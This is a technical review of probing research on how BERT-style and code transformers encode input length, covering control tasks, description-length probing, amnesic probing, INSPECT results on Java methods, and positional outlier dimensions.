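On the first layer of ELMo, a linear part-of-speech probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe was only 0.1 points more accurate on the real task but far better at memorising. Reducing its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy.

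This control task doesn't carry over to length, because it labels single words and length is a property of the whole input. One could give each sentence a random label instead, but the test sentences would be new, so no probe could beat chance. Selectivity would then equal accuracy minus chance, a comparison the majority baseline already provides.

A closer equivalent is to give each exact length a random label. SentLen's sentences have 5 to 28 words, so there are 24 lengths to distribute among six labels. To succeed, a probe would have to recover the exact length and memorise a table of 24 entries. A linear probe that relies on a single length direction can't do this, because its score for each label is a straight line in the length $z$, and each of the six lines can be the highest over at most one unbroken interval. The real bins fit this limit because they are unbroken intervals, but the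 random labels are scattered across lengths and don't.

A high score on the control would still be hard to interpret. The vector might hold a separate trace of every position, and then even a linear probe could learn the random table. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reported a score of 74.48% for its prompt-based probe on the part-of-speech control task, although other tests indicated that the probe itself could learn little. The paper concluded that using random labels does not rule out a contribution from the representation, since the vectors also encode word identity.

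Word-level control tasks remain common. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses the original method for part-of-speech tags. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) applied it to 25 models. Their probes identified a word's base form from early layers with 80% to 100% accuracy, but selectivity was near zero. For inflection, such as tense or plural, selectivity was 0.4 to 0.6 out of a maximum of 1.

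*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses controls closer to those a length probe needs. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed, which happens more often for states from early in the chain. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, so a probe can predict the label only by recovering the position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The probes beat this shuffled control in all 50 cases, with an average gain in area under the ROC curve of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, so position alone does not explain their performance.

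The shuffled control is useful for tasks where length is a confound. For a complexity probe, one would shuffle the complexity labels among methods of equal length. A probe trained on the shuffled labels could still learn that long methods tend to be complex, so the difference in accuracy between the real probe and this one would measure what information the vectors contain about complexity beyond length.

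### Controls that work for length

When length itself is the target, it makes more sense to change the input or the network than the labels.

| Control | What it preserves | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Inputs and architecture | Everything the model learned |
| Shuffled tokens | Length and vocabulary | Word order and syntax |
| Random tokens | Length | Word order, syntax and vocabulary |

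Adi and colleagues had already used both input controls in 2016. They shuffled the words given to their recurrent encoders, and they replaced the words with random ones when testing their averaged vectors. In a transformer, random tokens would also test whether a probe relies on punctuation.

Retraining the probe changes what a test on random tokens measures. A probe trained and tested on random tokens measures whether length is still decodable without normal text, while a probe trained on normal text and tested on random tokens measures whether the same readout still works. If only the retrained probe succeeds, the model still encodes length, but the original probe depended partly on content.

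Shuffling must also leave the count unchanged. Shuffling the characters or words of a text and tokenizing it again can change the number of subtokens, so it is safer to shuffle the subtokens themselves. In source code, the shuffled subtokens may no longer form the same lexer tokens, so the label should then be the subtoken count.

### Description length, which is not the length of code

A probe's accuracy does not measure the effort needed to achieve it. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring that effort in bits. In their setup, a sender and a receiver both have the vectors, but only the sender has the labels. The "codelength" is the number of bits needed to send the labels. It is unrelated to the length of source code, although it can be computed for a probe that predicts source code length.

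In the version that is easier to implement, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. Both sides train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block. For labels with $K$ classes, sent in blocks $B_1, \dots, B_S$, the total is

$$L = |B_1| \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S} \sum_{m \in B_j} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_j(y_m \mid x_m)},$$

where $|B_1|$ is the number of labels in the first block, $x_m$ and $y_m$ are the vector and the label of example $m$, and $q_j$ is the probability that a probe trained on all the blocks before $B_j$ gives to the correct label. The first block costs the full $\log_2 K$ bits per label. After that, a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing. A probe that learns from few examples therefore gives a short code.

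SentLen has 100,000 training sentences and six bins, so encoding the labels without a probe takes 258 kilobits. If a probe learns from the first 100 sentences to give the correct bin a probability of 0.9, each later label takes 0.15 bits, and the total is about 15 kilobits. If another probe needs 10,000 sentences to reach that probability, the total is about 40 kilobits, even though both probes end up equally accurate.

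Voita and Titov's measurements show the same contrast. On ELMo's word-embedding layer, their probe was more accurate on random control labels (96.3%) than on real part-of-speech tags (93.7%). But the random labels took 302 kilobits to encode, while the real ones took 173. In another comparison, part-of-speech accuracy on a partly randomised ELMo was within about 2 percentage points of accuracy on the trained one, but the code was 50% longer.

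For length, this method would be most useful where the accuracies are nearly equal, as at layer 5 of BERT. It could show whether training made length easier to learn from the vectors even though accuracy hardly changed. An untrained model is still necessary for comparison, because a short code shows that the regularity is strong but not what produced it.

### Can a representation add information about length?

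Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected to the whole idea that probing reveals what information a representation contains. Their measure is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. They wrote about syntax, but the argument is even cleaner for length:

1. An input $S$ determines its length $T$ exactly. The input therefore holds all the information there is about length, $I(T;S) = H(T)$. For six equally common bins, this is $\log_2 6 = 2.58$ bits.
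2. A frozen model computes its representation $R$ from the input alone. Processing cannot create information, so $I(T;R) \le I(T;S)$.
3. If different inputs always produce different vectors, one could in principle work back from the vector to the input, and $I(T;R)$ also equals 2.58 bits.
4. Representations that meet this condition therefore hold the same information about length, whether the model is trained or not. Differences in probe accuracy can only reflect how accessible the information is.

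Pimentel and colleagues consider the assumption in step 3 mild, because even randomly drawn vectors would practically never be identical. The assumption can fail if the probe reads the representation at a bad point, such as the first token of a causal model.

A probe's accuracy gives only a lower limit on the information a representation contains. Fano's inequality, a standard result, converts error rates into such limits in bits. For layer 12 of BERT, the trained model's accuracy of 69.5% guarantees about 1.0 of the 2.58 bits, and the untrained model's 90.9% guarantees about 1.9. The trained model may still contain at least as much information as the untrained one, even though the probe extracted less from it.

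Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can find, because it gives the tightest limit on how much information the vectors hold. They also criticised control tasks for penalising memorisation, which is part of knowing a language. In their own experiments, however, they estimated that BERT's vectors held 4.2% less information about Turkish parts of speech than simple word vectors did. According to their theory, BERT's vectors can't hold less, and they attributed the estimate to the difficulty of learning from limited data.

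The usual reply is that probing was always meant to measure how easily information can be extracted. Pimentel and colleagues accept that this is a meaningful aim and call for a rigorous definition of it. Ease matters because later parts of the network are also limited in what they can extract. An attention head applies linear maps to the vectors it receives, so it can extract length much more easily from a single direction than from an encoding that only a large network could decode.

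This reply seems right for length, where the amount of information was never in doubt. But it makes "BERT encodes length" an incomplete claim unless the type of probe and the amount of training data are also given. *Pareto Probing* (2020) likewise argues for judging probes on both accuracy and complexity, because researchers can game either one alone.

### Encoded without being needed

A model may make no use of information that a probe can easily extract. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (*Probing the Probing Paradigm*, 2020) trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For one set of encoders, they kept only training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still predicted tense from one type of encoder with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% when that type of encoder was trained on an equally large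 sample of mixed tenses.

Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the encoders started with. When Ravichander and colleagues used random word vectors instead, tense accuracy for the same type of encoder dropped from 82.5% to 61.4%, still above the 50% chance level.

The equivalent test for length would be to train a model only on inputs of one length, for example 20 tokens, and then probe it with inputs of many lengths. In a BERT-style model, the position vectors beyond 20 would stay untrained, which would make the result hard to interpret. The random-weight test is a simpler way to show the same thing, since a network that has not been trained on any task still has a length score above 90%.

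In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses the properties that probes find. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions that probe relied on from BERT's vectors, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then put the altered vectors back into the model. If BERT became worse at predicting words, that suggested it had been using the property.

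Removing directions can do damage regardless of what they encode, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. The results for BERT's last layer, with no words masked, show why this control is necessary.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
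| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

BERT predicts words with about 94% accuracy before anything is removed. Removing part-of-speech information lowers accuracy far more than removing random directions, so BERT seems to use it. Removing grammatical relations deletes 738 of 768 directions, and deleting that many at random would do most of the same damage. Phrase boundaries are easy to decode, but removing them does no harm when the words are unmasked. When the words are masked, as in BERT's training, removing phrase boundaries lowers accuracy by up to about a point more than the random control does.

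To apply this to length, a researcher would have to intervene at an earlier layer or on all the tokens. BERT predicts a masked word from that word's own vector, so deleting length from the summary token at the last layer could not affect the prediction. If the intervention comes early, later layers may recompute length from the remaining position information.

Length directions may also overlap with those that encode position, which a model needs for word order. To check for such side effects, Elazar and colleagues give the correct value of the property back to the model, retrain the final part and see whether performance recovers. If performance did not recover after the length was restored, the intervention must have removed something else as well.

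Recent work often combines a probe with some test of the model's sensitivity, but these tests differ in strength. Li and Subramani shifted vectors from one inflection towards another and reported high success rates. They judged success by their own probe's output, so the result shows that the shifts can change that output but doesn't establish whether they would change the model's next word.

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, looked at the model's prediction error instead. They used selectivity to measure how decodable a concept was, and separately measured how much of the error's gradient lay along the probe's directions. This second measure first peaked before decodability rose fastest for 11 of 12 concepts in one model and 9 of 12 in another. A gradient describes the effect of very small changes, so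 it is weaker evidence that the model uses a concept than removing the concept would be. But the method would suit length well, because it can show whether prediction depends on a direction while the model is forming that direction.

### Decodable, learned and used

The criticisms separate three claims that people often make on the strength of one accuracy figure.

| Claim about length | Test it requires |
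|---|---|
| Decodable: a probe can read it from the vectors | Accuracy above the majority baseline on new inputs |
| Learned: training made it more accessible | Higher accuracy, or a shorter description length, than on the same architecture with random weights |
| Used: the model's output depends on it | Removing or changing it alters the output more than an equally large random change, and restoring it repairs the damage |

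Sentence length can be decoded from BERT's summary token at every layer. Training made it slightly easier to decode in the first few layers and much harder in the upper ones. The SentLen scores don't show whether BERT uses this information. Finding out requires an intervention, such as ablating a counting subspace, which researchers later did for character counts.

A model can use a property without having learned to encode it. The architecture may supply a trace of length before training, and later layers may come to rely on that trace during training. In that case the probe would score no better on the trained network than on one with random weights, yet removing the length information would change the model's output. Equal scores also don't prove that the two networks encode length in the same way, since training could replace a positional artefact with a learned signal that is just as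 easy to read.

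## 2021–2024: Predicting the length of code from code transformers

In 2021, Karmakar and Robbes applied the length test, previously used on English sentences, to Java methods. They expected length to be easy to predict. All four models they probed scored far above chance on it, but two of the other three tasks were easier.

### Four models and four tasks

The Java methods came from 50K-C, a collection of projects that compile. Each task had 10,000 examples, spread evenly over its classes. The length task used the five bins of 50 lexer tokens. The syntax task was to identify a token's node type in the program's syntax tree, out of 20 types. The structural task was to predict a method's cyclomatic complexity, from 0 to 9, and the semantic task was to detect misspelled type names, such as `flaot` for `float`.

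BERT, trained on English books and Wikipedia, was the baseline. The other three models were trained on CodeSearchNet, a collection of 6.4 million methods in six programming languages. CodeBERT and CodeBERTa were trained on code and its documentation. GraphCodeBERT was also trained on data-flow information, which links each variable to the places its value comes from.

| Model | Length | Syntax | Complexity | Misspelled types |
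|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 20.00% | 5.00% | 10.00% | 50.00% |
| BERT | 76.05% | 89.90% | 42.65% | 86.85% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 71.10% | 85.50% | 46.70% | 97.20% |
| CodeBERTa | 70.35% | 92.55% | 40.80% | 90.10% |
| CodeBERT | 68.15% | 89.45% | 41.40% | 93.85% |

Because the chance levels differ so much, it helps to rescale each accuracy $a$ by its chance level $c$:

$$\frac{a - c}{100 - c}.$$

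On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is a perfect score, BERT's 76.05% on length becomes 0.70. The best scores on the other tasks are 0.94 for misspelled types, 0.92 for syntax and 0.41 for complexity. By this measure, linear probes were better at detecting two swapped letters in a type name than at predicting a method's approximate length.

Every accuracy in the table is a multiple of 0.05 points, which is what a test set of 2,000 methods would produce. With $n$ test items and an accuracy of $p$, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For BERT's length score this is

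$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7605 \times 0.2395}{2000}} \approx 0.0095,$$

or about one point, so the 95% margin is 1.9 points either way. The difference between two models has a margin of about 2.8 points if their errors are independent. It is probably smaller in practice, since all the models faced the same test methods and are likely to have failed on many of the same ones.

BERT's 4.95-point lead over GraphCodeBERT is too large to be sampling noise. The order of the three code models is less certain. GraphCodeBERT's 0.75-point lead over CodeBERTa is within the margin of sampling error, and its 2.95-point lead over CodeBERT only just exceeds that margin.

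### Nine models in INSPECT

The 2023 suite, *INSPECT*, tests eight code models and BERT. It splits the data 60-20-20, so each probe is trained on 6,000 methods and tested on 2,000. Karmakar and Robbes trained a probe on every layer and reported the best one for each model. They considered the length task harder than it looks because the probe reads only one summary token, so "the amount of information the models can use may be limited".

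| Model | Design | Length accuracy | Difference from BERT | Beyond sampling error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeReviewer | Encoder-decoder | 88.5% | +7.2 | Yes |
| PLBART | Encoder-decoder | 86.7% | +5.4 | Yes |
| CodeT5 | Encoder-decoder | 86.3% | +5.0 | Yes |
| CodeBERTa | Encoder | 83.4% | +2.1 | No |
| CodeBERT | Encoder | 82.8% | +1.5 | No |
| UniXcoder | Encoder-decoder, run as an encoder | 81.8% | +0.5 | No |
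| BERT | Encoder | 81.3% | – | – |
| GraphCodeBERT | Encoder | 80.0% | −1.3 | No |
| JavaBERT | Encoder | 75.2% | −6.1 | Yes |

Six code models beat BERT, but only three beat it by more than the margin of sampling error, which is about 2.4 points.

Those three are encoder-decoders, in which one stack of layers processes the input, as in BERT, and another generates the output one token at a time. The lowest-scoring, CodeT5, still beat the best encoder by 2.9 points, a gap that also exceeds sampling error. Karmakar and Robbes suggest that the architecture may affect how a model encodes length. They note that UniXcoder, which can work as an encoder-decoder but was run only as an encoder in their tests, did no better than BERT.

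The training objective could also be responsible. PLBART learned to reconstruct code after tokens were removed, and CodeT5 learned to fill in masked spans of one to five tokens. Both tasks require predicting how many tokens to generate, as did the training of the 2018 autoencoders, whose vectors could be used to predict length almost perfectly.

A third possibility is that the probes read from tokens at different positions. For models without a BERT-style summary token, Karmakar and Robbes used the token recommended in each model's documentation, which may not always be in the same place. A token at the end of the input would make the task easier, because its position indicates the length. The published scores can't separate the three explanations, because the models differ in all three respects.

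Karmakar and Robbes also ranked the layers of each 12-layer model by accuracy and averaged the ranks. For length, the ranks peak broadly in the first half of the layers and are clearly lower in the last ones. BERT showed the same pattern for the length of English sentences. The ranks show which layers predict length most accurately, but not how many points accuracy falls in the later layers.

### Why the two studies disagree

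All four models from 2021 scored higher in 2023, but by very different amounts.

| Model | 2021 | 2023 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 76.05% | 81.3% | 5.3 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 71.10% | 80.0% | 8.9 |
| CodeBERTa | 70.35% | 83.4% | 13.1 |
| CodeBERT | 68.15% | 82.8% | 14.7 |

BERT went from first of the four to third, and CodeBERT went from 7.9 points behind BERT to 1.5 points ahead. Sampling error is too small to explain a swing of 9.4 points. The models are nominally the same, so the cause is more likely the methods or the probing procedure, both of which changed.

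| | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the methods | Large projects in 50K-C | JEMMA, 8 million methods derived from 50K-C |
| Simple getters and setters | No exclusion described | Left out |
| Long methods | No preference described | Shorter methods preferred |
| Comments, tabs and line breaks | No removal described | Removed |
| Readout point | Vectors from the hidden layers | Summary token at each layer |
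| Probe training | Linear classifier | Linear classifier with tuned regularisation and early stopping |

Leaving out getters and setters should have lowered the scores, because these methods just return or set a single value, so they are short and easy to place in the first bin. Other changes, perhaps better tuning of the probe, must have more than made up for the loss.

Another possible explanation is the removal of comments and line breaks, which may also explain why the code models gained more than BERT. BERT's tokenizer discards spaces and line breaks. The tokenizer that CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT share with GPT-2 and RoBERTa (a retrained version of BERT, also for English) keeps them, so line breaks and indentation raise the subtoken count but not the lexer token count, as in the `add_numbers` example. If the 2021 inputs kept their original layout, the subtoken count would have been a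 less reliable guide to the label for the code models but not for BERT, and removing the layout would have helped the code models most.

This is a conjecture, and it can't be the full explanation, because CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT have the same tokenizer but CodeBERT gained almost six points more.

### Explanations for BERT's performance

Karmakar and Robbes were not very surprised that BERT predicted length best, since it had been trained on so much text and the task was only to predict the number of tokens. They were more surprised that BERT scored close to the code models on syntax and complexity. They thought it more likely that the code models had encoded these properties less effectively than expected than that BERT had learned much about code.

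By 2023 they described length as the only task in the suite that is not about source code as such, and so the only one where they had expected BERT to be competitive. It was also the only task on which GraphCodeBERT fell below BERT. They suggested that a model trained to attend to structure and data flow may extract length less well because length doesn't depend on either. The 2023 gap of only 1.3 points may be noise, but the 2021 gap was almost five points, too large to be noise.

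JavaBERT has the same architecture and masked-token training objective as BERT, but it learned from about three million Java files. It scored 6.1 points below BERT. Training on Java, the test language, did not make code length easier to predict from the model's representations, and may have made it harder.

The summary token could be part of the reason. BERT's second training task, judging whether two sentences belong together, relies on the summary token's vector. RoBERTa and the models derived from it dropped that task, and JavaBERT learned only from masked tokens, so their training did not directly require the summary token to describe the whole input.

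In *Utilization of Pre-trained Language Models for Adapter-based Knowledge Transfer in Software Engineering*, Saberi, Fard and Chen (2023) ran the 2021 length task on RoBERTa. It scored consistently higher than CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT. RoBERTa learned from English without the sentence-pair task, so an English model can beat the code models without that task. All three models use the same vocabulary, so tokenization can't explain the result.

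Saberi and colleagues were mainly interested in adapters, small modules inserted into each layer of a frozen model. An adapter shrinks a vector, applies a simple nonlinear function, expands the result to the original size and adds it back in. Training changes only the adapters, and a set for one programming language has about 7.4 million parameters, compared with 123 million in RoBERTa.

RoBERTa with adapters trained on code scored about as high on length prediction as CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT did without adapters. In most layers, adapters lowered CodeBERT's scores and made little difference to GraphCodeBERT's. Accuracy peaked around the fourth layer, where RoBERTa with adapters had the highest score of all. Saberi and colleagues plot these results as curves and give no exact accuracies.

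Together with JavaBERT's low score, this suggests that training an English-style encoder on code tends to make length slightly harder to predict from the encoder's representations. The evidence is limited. The adapter study reused the 2021 methods, so it can't show whether the pattern comes from the models or from that dataset, and *INSPECT* did not include RoBERTa.

None of these studies tested copies of the models with random weights. Comparing the code models with BERT can show the effect of training on code, but not the effect of training in general. A probe could predict the length of English sentences from an untrained BERT with over 90% accuracy, so most of the accuracy on Java methods might also come from the architecture.

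### Why the score is not 100%

A lexer gets the length right every time, while the best probe is wrong on 11.5% of methods. How far off its estimates are depends on the width of the bins. Suppose that the probe's estimate of the length has a normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$. Mistakes then cluster around the bin edges. If methods are spread evenly along the length scale, the expected number of mistakes at each edge equals the number of methods in a stretch of

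$$\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.8\,\sigma$$

tokens. Five bins of 50 tokens have four inner edges and cover 250 tokens, so the share of mistakes is about

$$\frac{4 \times 0.8\,\sigma}{250} \approx 0.013\,\sigma.$$

CodeReviewer's 88.5% accuracy corresponds to a $\sigma$ of 9 tokens, assuming that the 2023 bins kept their width. BERT's 81.3% corresponds to about 15 tokens, and CodeBERT's 68.15% in 2021 to about 25. A probe with CodeReviewer's accuracy could therefore estimate length quite well and still put one method in nine in the wrong bin.

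Edge errors result from imprecision rather than causing it. If they account for the probe's mistakes, nearly all the mistakes should fall in the neighbouring bin. A confusion matrix, which shows how often the probe mistakes each class for each of the others, would show whether they do. The *INSPECT* software produces these matrices, but Karmakar and Robbes discuss only those for the counting and complexity tasks.

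#### Lexer tokens against subtokens

One source of imprecision is that the labels count lexer tokens while the model receives subtokens. *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes* (Troshin and Chirkova, 2022) gives the example of the method name `getStatus`, one lexer token that becomes two subtokens, `get` and `Status`. The statement `return getStatus();` has five lexer tokens. It has six subtokens if only the name is split, or four if the tokenizer also merges `();` into one.

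A method with 48 lexer tokens has 60 subtokens if twelve of those tokens are names like `getStatus`. A method with 52 lexer tokens has only 42 subtokens if its names are short and it contains five merged `();` groups. The first method belongs in the bin below the 50-token edge and the second in the bin above it, so a probe that placed methods by subtoken count would get at least one of them wrong.

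Let the number of subtokens per lexer token vary between methods with a relative standard deviation of $c$. Even a perfect reading of the subtoken count then leaves an error of about $cL$ in the lexer count of a method of length $L$. Adding up the mistakes at the edges, which lie at 50, 100, 150 and 200 tokens, gives

$$\frac{0.8\,c\,(50 + 100 + 150 + 200)}{250} = 1.6\,c.$$

A spread of 7% would account for CodeReviewer's entire shortfall, and 12% would account for BERT's. Differences in naming style could easily produce a spread that large, but none of these studies measured the spread. A study could do so without a language model by counting each method's subtokens and predicting its bin from that count alone. The resulting accuracy would be a more realistic ceiling for the probe than 100%.

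The mismatch can't explain differences between models that share a tokenizer, such as CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT. Their scores differed by 2.8 points in 2023, slightly more than sampling error would explain.

#### Other possible causes

Truncation should matter little for the length task. Models with a limit of 512 subtokens cut off about 3% of the methods in *INSPECT*, averaged over its tasks. A truncated method almost certainly belongs in the top length bin, and what remains is still as long as any input the model can receive, so the probe can classify it correctly without seeing the end.

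The single summary vector, which Karmakar and Robbes emphasised, is large enough to hold a length, since one direction in it would be enough. In the tests on English, BERT's summary token predicted sentence length with 96% accuracy at its best layer. But those sentences had at most 28 words, and a Java method can be many times longer. Running the same code probe on an average of all the token vectors would show how much using the summary token reduces accuracy.

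Only one candidate explanation, the amount of training data for the probe, has been tested directly. When Karmakar and Robbes reduced the datasets from 10,000 examples to 1,000, accuracy fell by almost five points on average across the tasks. A code probe trains on only 6,000 methods, compared with 100,000 sentences for the English length task, so more data might still raise its score.

| Possible cause | Evidence | Status |
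|---|---|---|
| Lexer tokens differ from subtokens | A 7% spread in the ratio would cost 11.5 points | Reasoning only |
| Errors at bin edges | Follow from any imprecise estimate | Reasoning only |
| Truncation | Affects about 3% of methods, mostly in the top bin | Frequency measured, effect on length untested |
| Single summary vector | Holds English sentence length well | Untested on code |
| Too little training data | Ten times the data added almost five points on average | Tested, but reported only across all tasks |

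### What length says about the other tasks

Karmakar and Robbes kept the length task mainly as a reference for the other fourteen. The table gives the best score any model reached on some of these tasks, rescaled as before.

| Task | Classes | Best accuracy | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelled type | 2 | 95.9% | 0.92 |
| Length | 5 | 88.5% | 0.86 |
| Category of a keyword or operator | 10 | 79.2% | 0.77 |
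| Maximum indentation | 5 | 64.7% | 0.56 |
| Two adjacent tokens swapped | 2 | 71.2% | 0.42 |
| Number of control structures (`if`, `for` and so on) | 10 | 39.5% | 0.33 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 10 | 39.5% | 0.33 |
| Number of distinct variables | 10 | 33.7% | 0.26 |
| Number of distinct operators | 10 | 24.0% | 0.16 |

The high length scores rule out some simple explanations for the low scores on other tasks. CodeReviewer has the best length score, 88.5%, but scores only 28.1% on cyclomatic complexity, below BERT's 34.6%. The probing code evidently works for CodeReviewer, and its summary vector carries information about the whole method, so its weakness on complexity has a more specific cause. Some of the complexity scores may themselves come from method size.

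The operator task requires the exact number, while the length task accepts anything within the right 50-token interval, so the fivefold difference in the table does not mean that models encode length five times as well. If the probe's error has a standard deviation of 9 tokens, as estimated above for CodeReviewer, the probe would give the exact length only about 4% of the time. A fairer comparison would use bins that are equally wide relative to the spread of each count.

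### Length after fine-tuning

In *Scaling Laws Behind Code Understanding Model* (2024), Lin, Dong and colleagues reused the 2021 tasks to find out why their model, CoLSBERT, performed well. CoLSBERT is a BERT-style encoder with 1.5 billion parameters and 32 layers. Its only training task was to fill in masked tokens, and it was trained on 351 billion tokens of code.

They fine-tuned it and three smaller models for two practical tasks before probing the last layer. Code search matches an English query to a function, and clone detection finds programs that solve the same problem. The table's two performance columns show the standard ranking scores for these tasks, where 100 is perfect.

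| Model | Code search performance | Length accuracy afterwards | Clone detection performance | Length accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 70.2 | 39.77% | 83.79 | 54.45% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 72.1 | 43.43% | 85.50 | 46.60% |
| UniXcoder | 74.4 | 49.92% | 89.56 | 56.40% |
| CoLSBERT | 77.0 | 61.21% | 92.91 | 70.50% |

These accuracies are not comparable with those from 2021. CodeBERT's drop from 68.15% to 39.77% reflects both fine-tuning and probing only the last layer, where length is usually hard to predict. In CoLSBERT fine-tuned for code search, length accuracy declined layer by layer.

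Lin and colleagues attribute CoLSBERT's lead to the large amount of code used in its masked-token training, and suspect that the other models' extra training tasks may have hurt their length scores. Either is possible, but CoLSBERT also has more than ten times as many parameters as CodeBERT. Its vectors have 1,920 values instead of the smaller models' 768, so its linear probe is also larger, with 9,605 parameters instead of 3,845.

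The better a model is at code search, the more accurately a probe can predict code length from it. In 2018, Conneau and colleagues found the opposite tendency among sentence encoders and argued that good encoders discard information about length. Four models are too few to establish a rule, and scale may account for CoLSBERT's position, but the results show that a strong encoder can retain this information.

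All four models have length scores 3 to 15 points higher after clone detection than after code search. This may be due to how the tasks compare vectors. In both, Lin and colleagues average a text's token vectors, scale the average to a fixed norm and take dot products. Code search has to match a short English query to a much longer function, so traces of length in the vectors make matching harder. Two programs that solve the same problem are more likely to be similar in length, so training on clone detection may remove fewer of these traces.

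The comparison has a flaw, however. The code search accuracies can't come from a single run on 2,000 test methods, because they are not multiples of 0.05 percentage points. The clone detection accuracies could, so the test conditions may have differed.

### Length as a baseline

Troshin and Chirkova use length as a baseline rather than as one of their eight probing tasks for code. In the task of predicting the depth of a program's syntax tree, they compare their probes with a linear regression that uses only the number of tokens. This regression did better than always guessing the median depth, so length is informative about depth, but the probes on pretrained models did better still. They treat length as a shortcut to rule out, much as the English tree-depth task did.

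Their ablations could be used to study length directly. When they replaced all punctuation with a mask symbol, probes on the code model PLBART did worse on almost every task, while masking keywords made little difference. Because replacing each punctuation mark with one symbol leaves the number of lexer tokens unchanged, the same experiment would show whether a length probe relies on brackets and semicolons, which long methods contain in large numbers.

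### The gap in decoder-only models

The length studies above leave out decoder-only models, which make up most current code models. Karmakar and Robbes tried two, CodeGPT and CodeGen, but dropped them because both scored very low. They suggested that decoders may be harder to probe, or that models trained on a continuous stream of files do not clearly represent where a function ends.

A poorly chosen readout point would have the same effect. A probe that reads the first token of a causal model can't predict length better than chance. For tasks about a whole snippet, Troshin and Chirkova averaged the vectors of all subtokens, and they could include a version of CodeGPT. It did worse than the other models mainly at detecting misused variables, perhaps because it sees only the code to the left. Their tasks were different, so this is only a hint that the readout point was the problem.

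No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the length task on a decoder-only code model. Several come close:

- Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2025), in *LPASS*, probed BERT and the decoder-only model Gemma on C and C++ code. They mention the number of lines as an example of something a probe could predict, but chose cyclomatic complexity and a measure called Halstead difficulty because these are harder.
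- *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (2025) uses linear regression to predict code metrics from the embeddings of language models. Most of the metrics are counts, such as the number of pointer arithmetic operations, and the regressions predict their logarithms. The metrics cover only the part of a function that fits into the model's input, which avoids labels that depend on truncated code.
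- *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reads the last prompt token of Qwen3-4B, a decoder-only model, to predict whether the code it is about to write will be correct. Prompt length serves only as a baseline, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.657.
- *How Much is Left?* makes length the target, but it is the length of the model's remaining output, not of its input.

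The missing experiment would be easy to run, since the 2021 methods are public and a linear probe trains quickly. It would need an untrained copy of the model for comparison, because a high score at the last token could reflect only how the model marks position.

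## 2021–2025: How position and length enter transformer vectors

Because later tokens can't affect earlier ones in a causal model, the vector at position 300 of a long text is the same as the last token's vector would be if the text stopped there. A probe that predicts position in such a model therefore also predicts length from the last token's vector, though most of the texts it is tested on are cut off mid-sentence. Nobody seems to have run the code length task on a decoder-only model, but research on position gives a fair idea of what to expect.

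In BERT-style models, the summary token always comes first, so its position carries no information about the input's length. Any length information in its vector must come from the other tokens.

### Outlier dimensions in BERT and RoBERTa

Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2021), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, found that the same few dimensions hold extreme values in every layer of BERT and RoBERTa, and traced this pattern to the models' learned position vectors. They ran film reviews and Quora questions through both models and collected over 3.5 million token vectors from each. In 96.6% of BERT's vectors, the smallest of the 768 values was in dimension 557. In RoBERTa's vectors, the largest value was always in dimension 588, and the smallest was in dimension 77 in 88.2% of cases.

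The same dimensions stand out in the position vectors. In RoBERTa, dimension 588 holds the largest value in 99.8% of the position vectors from the fourth onward. In BERT, dimension 557 is extreme only in the vector for the first position, which always belongs to the summary token. Luo and colleagues think that layer normalisation spreads this extreme value to the other tokens. It rescales a vector's values to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then multiplies each dimension by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. All tokens share the same gains and biases, so a large gain in dimension 557 affects them all.

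To test the link with position, they trained a linear probe on each layer to predict which of 300 positions a token came from. The probes were almost perfectly accurate in the lowest three layers and less accurate higher up, especially in BERT. They then measured how much each dimension contributed to the prediction by multiplying its value by the probe's weight for that dimension. BERT's dimension 557 and RoBERTa's dimension 588 contributed most in every layer.

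That measure can mislead because the probe had no bias term and could use any dimension with a large, nearly constant value as a substitute. Such a dimension would show a high contribution even if it didn't vary with position, and Luo and colleagues note that the outlier values vary little between tokens.

Their retraining experiment is better evidence. They trained two RoBERTa models from scratch on Wikipedia, one without position vectors. The standard model again developed an outlier, this time in dimension 81, which held the largest value in 82.6% of its vectors. The model without position vectors had no outliers, but it also learned far less. Its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the missing words, was 354.0, against 4.3 for the standard model, so the lack of outliers may partly reflect poor training.

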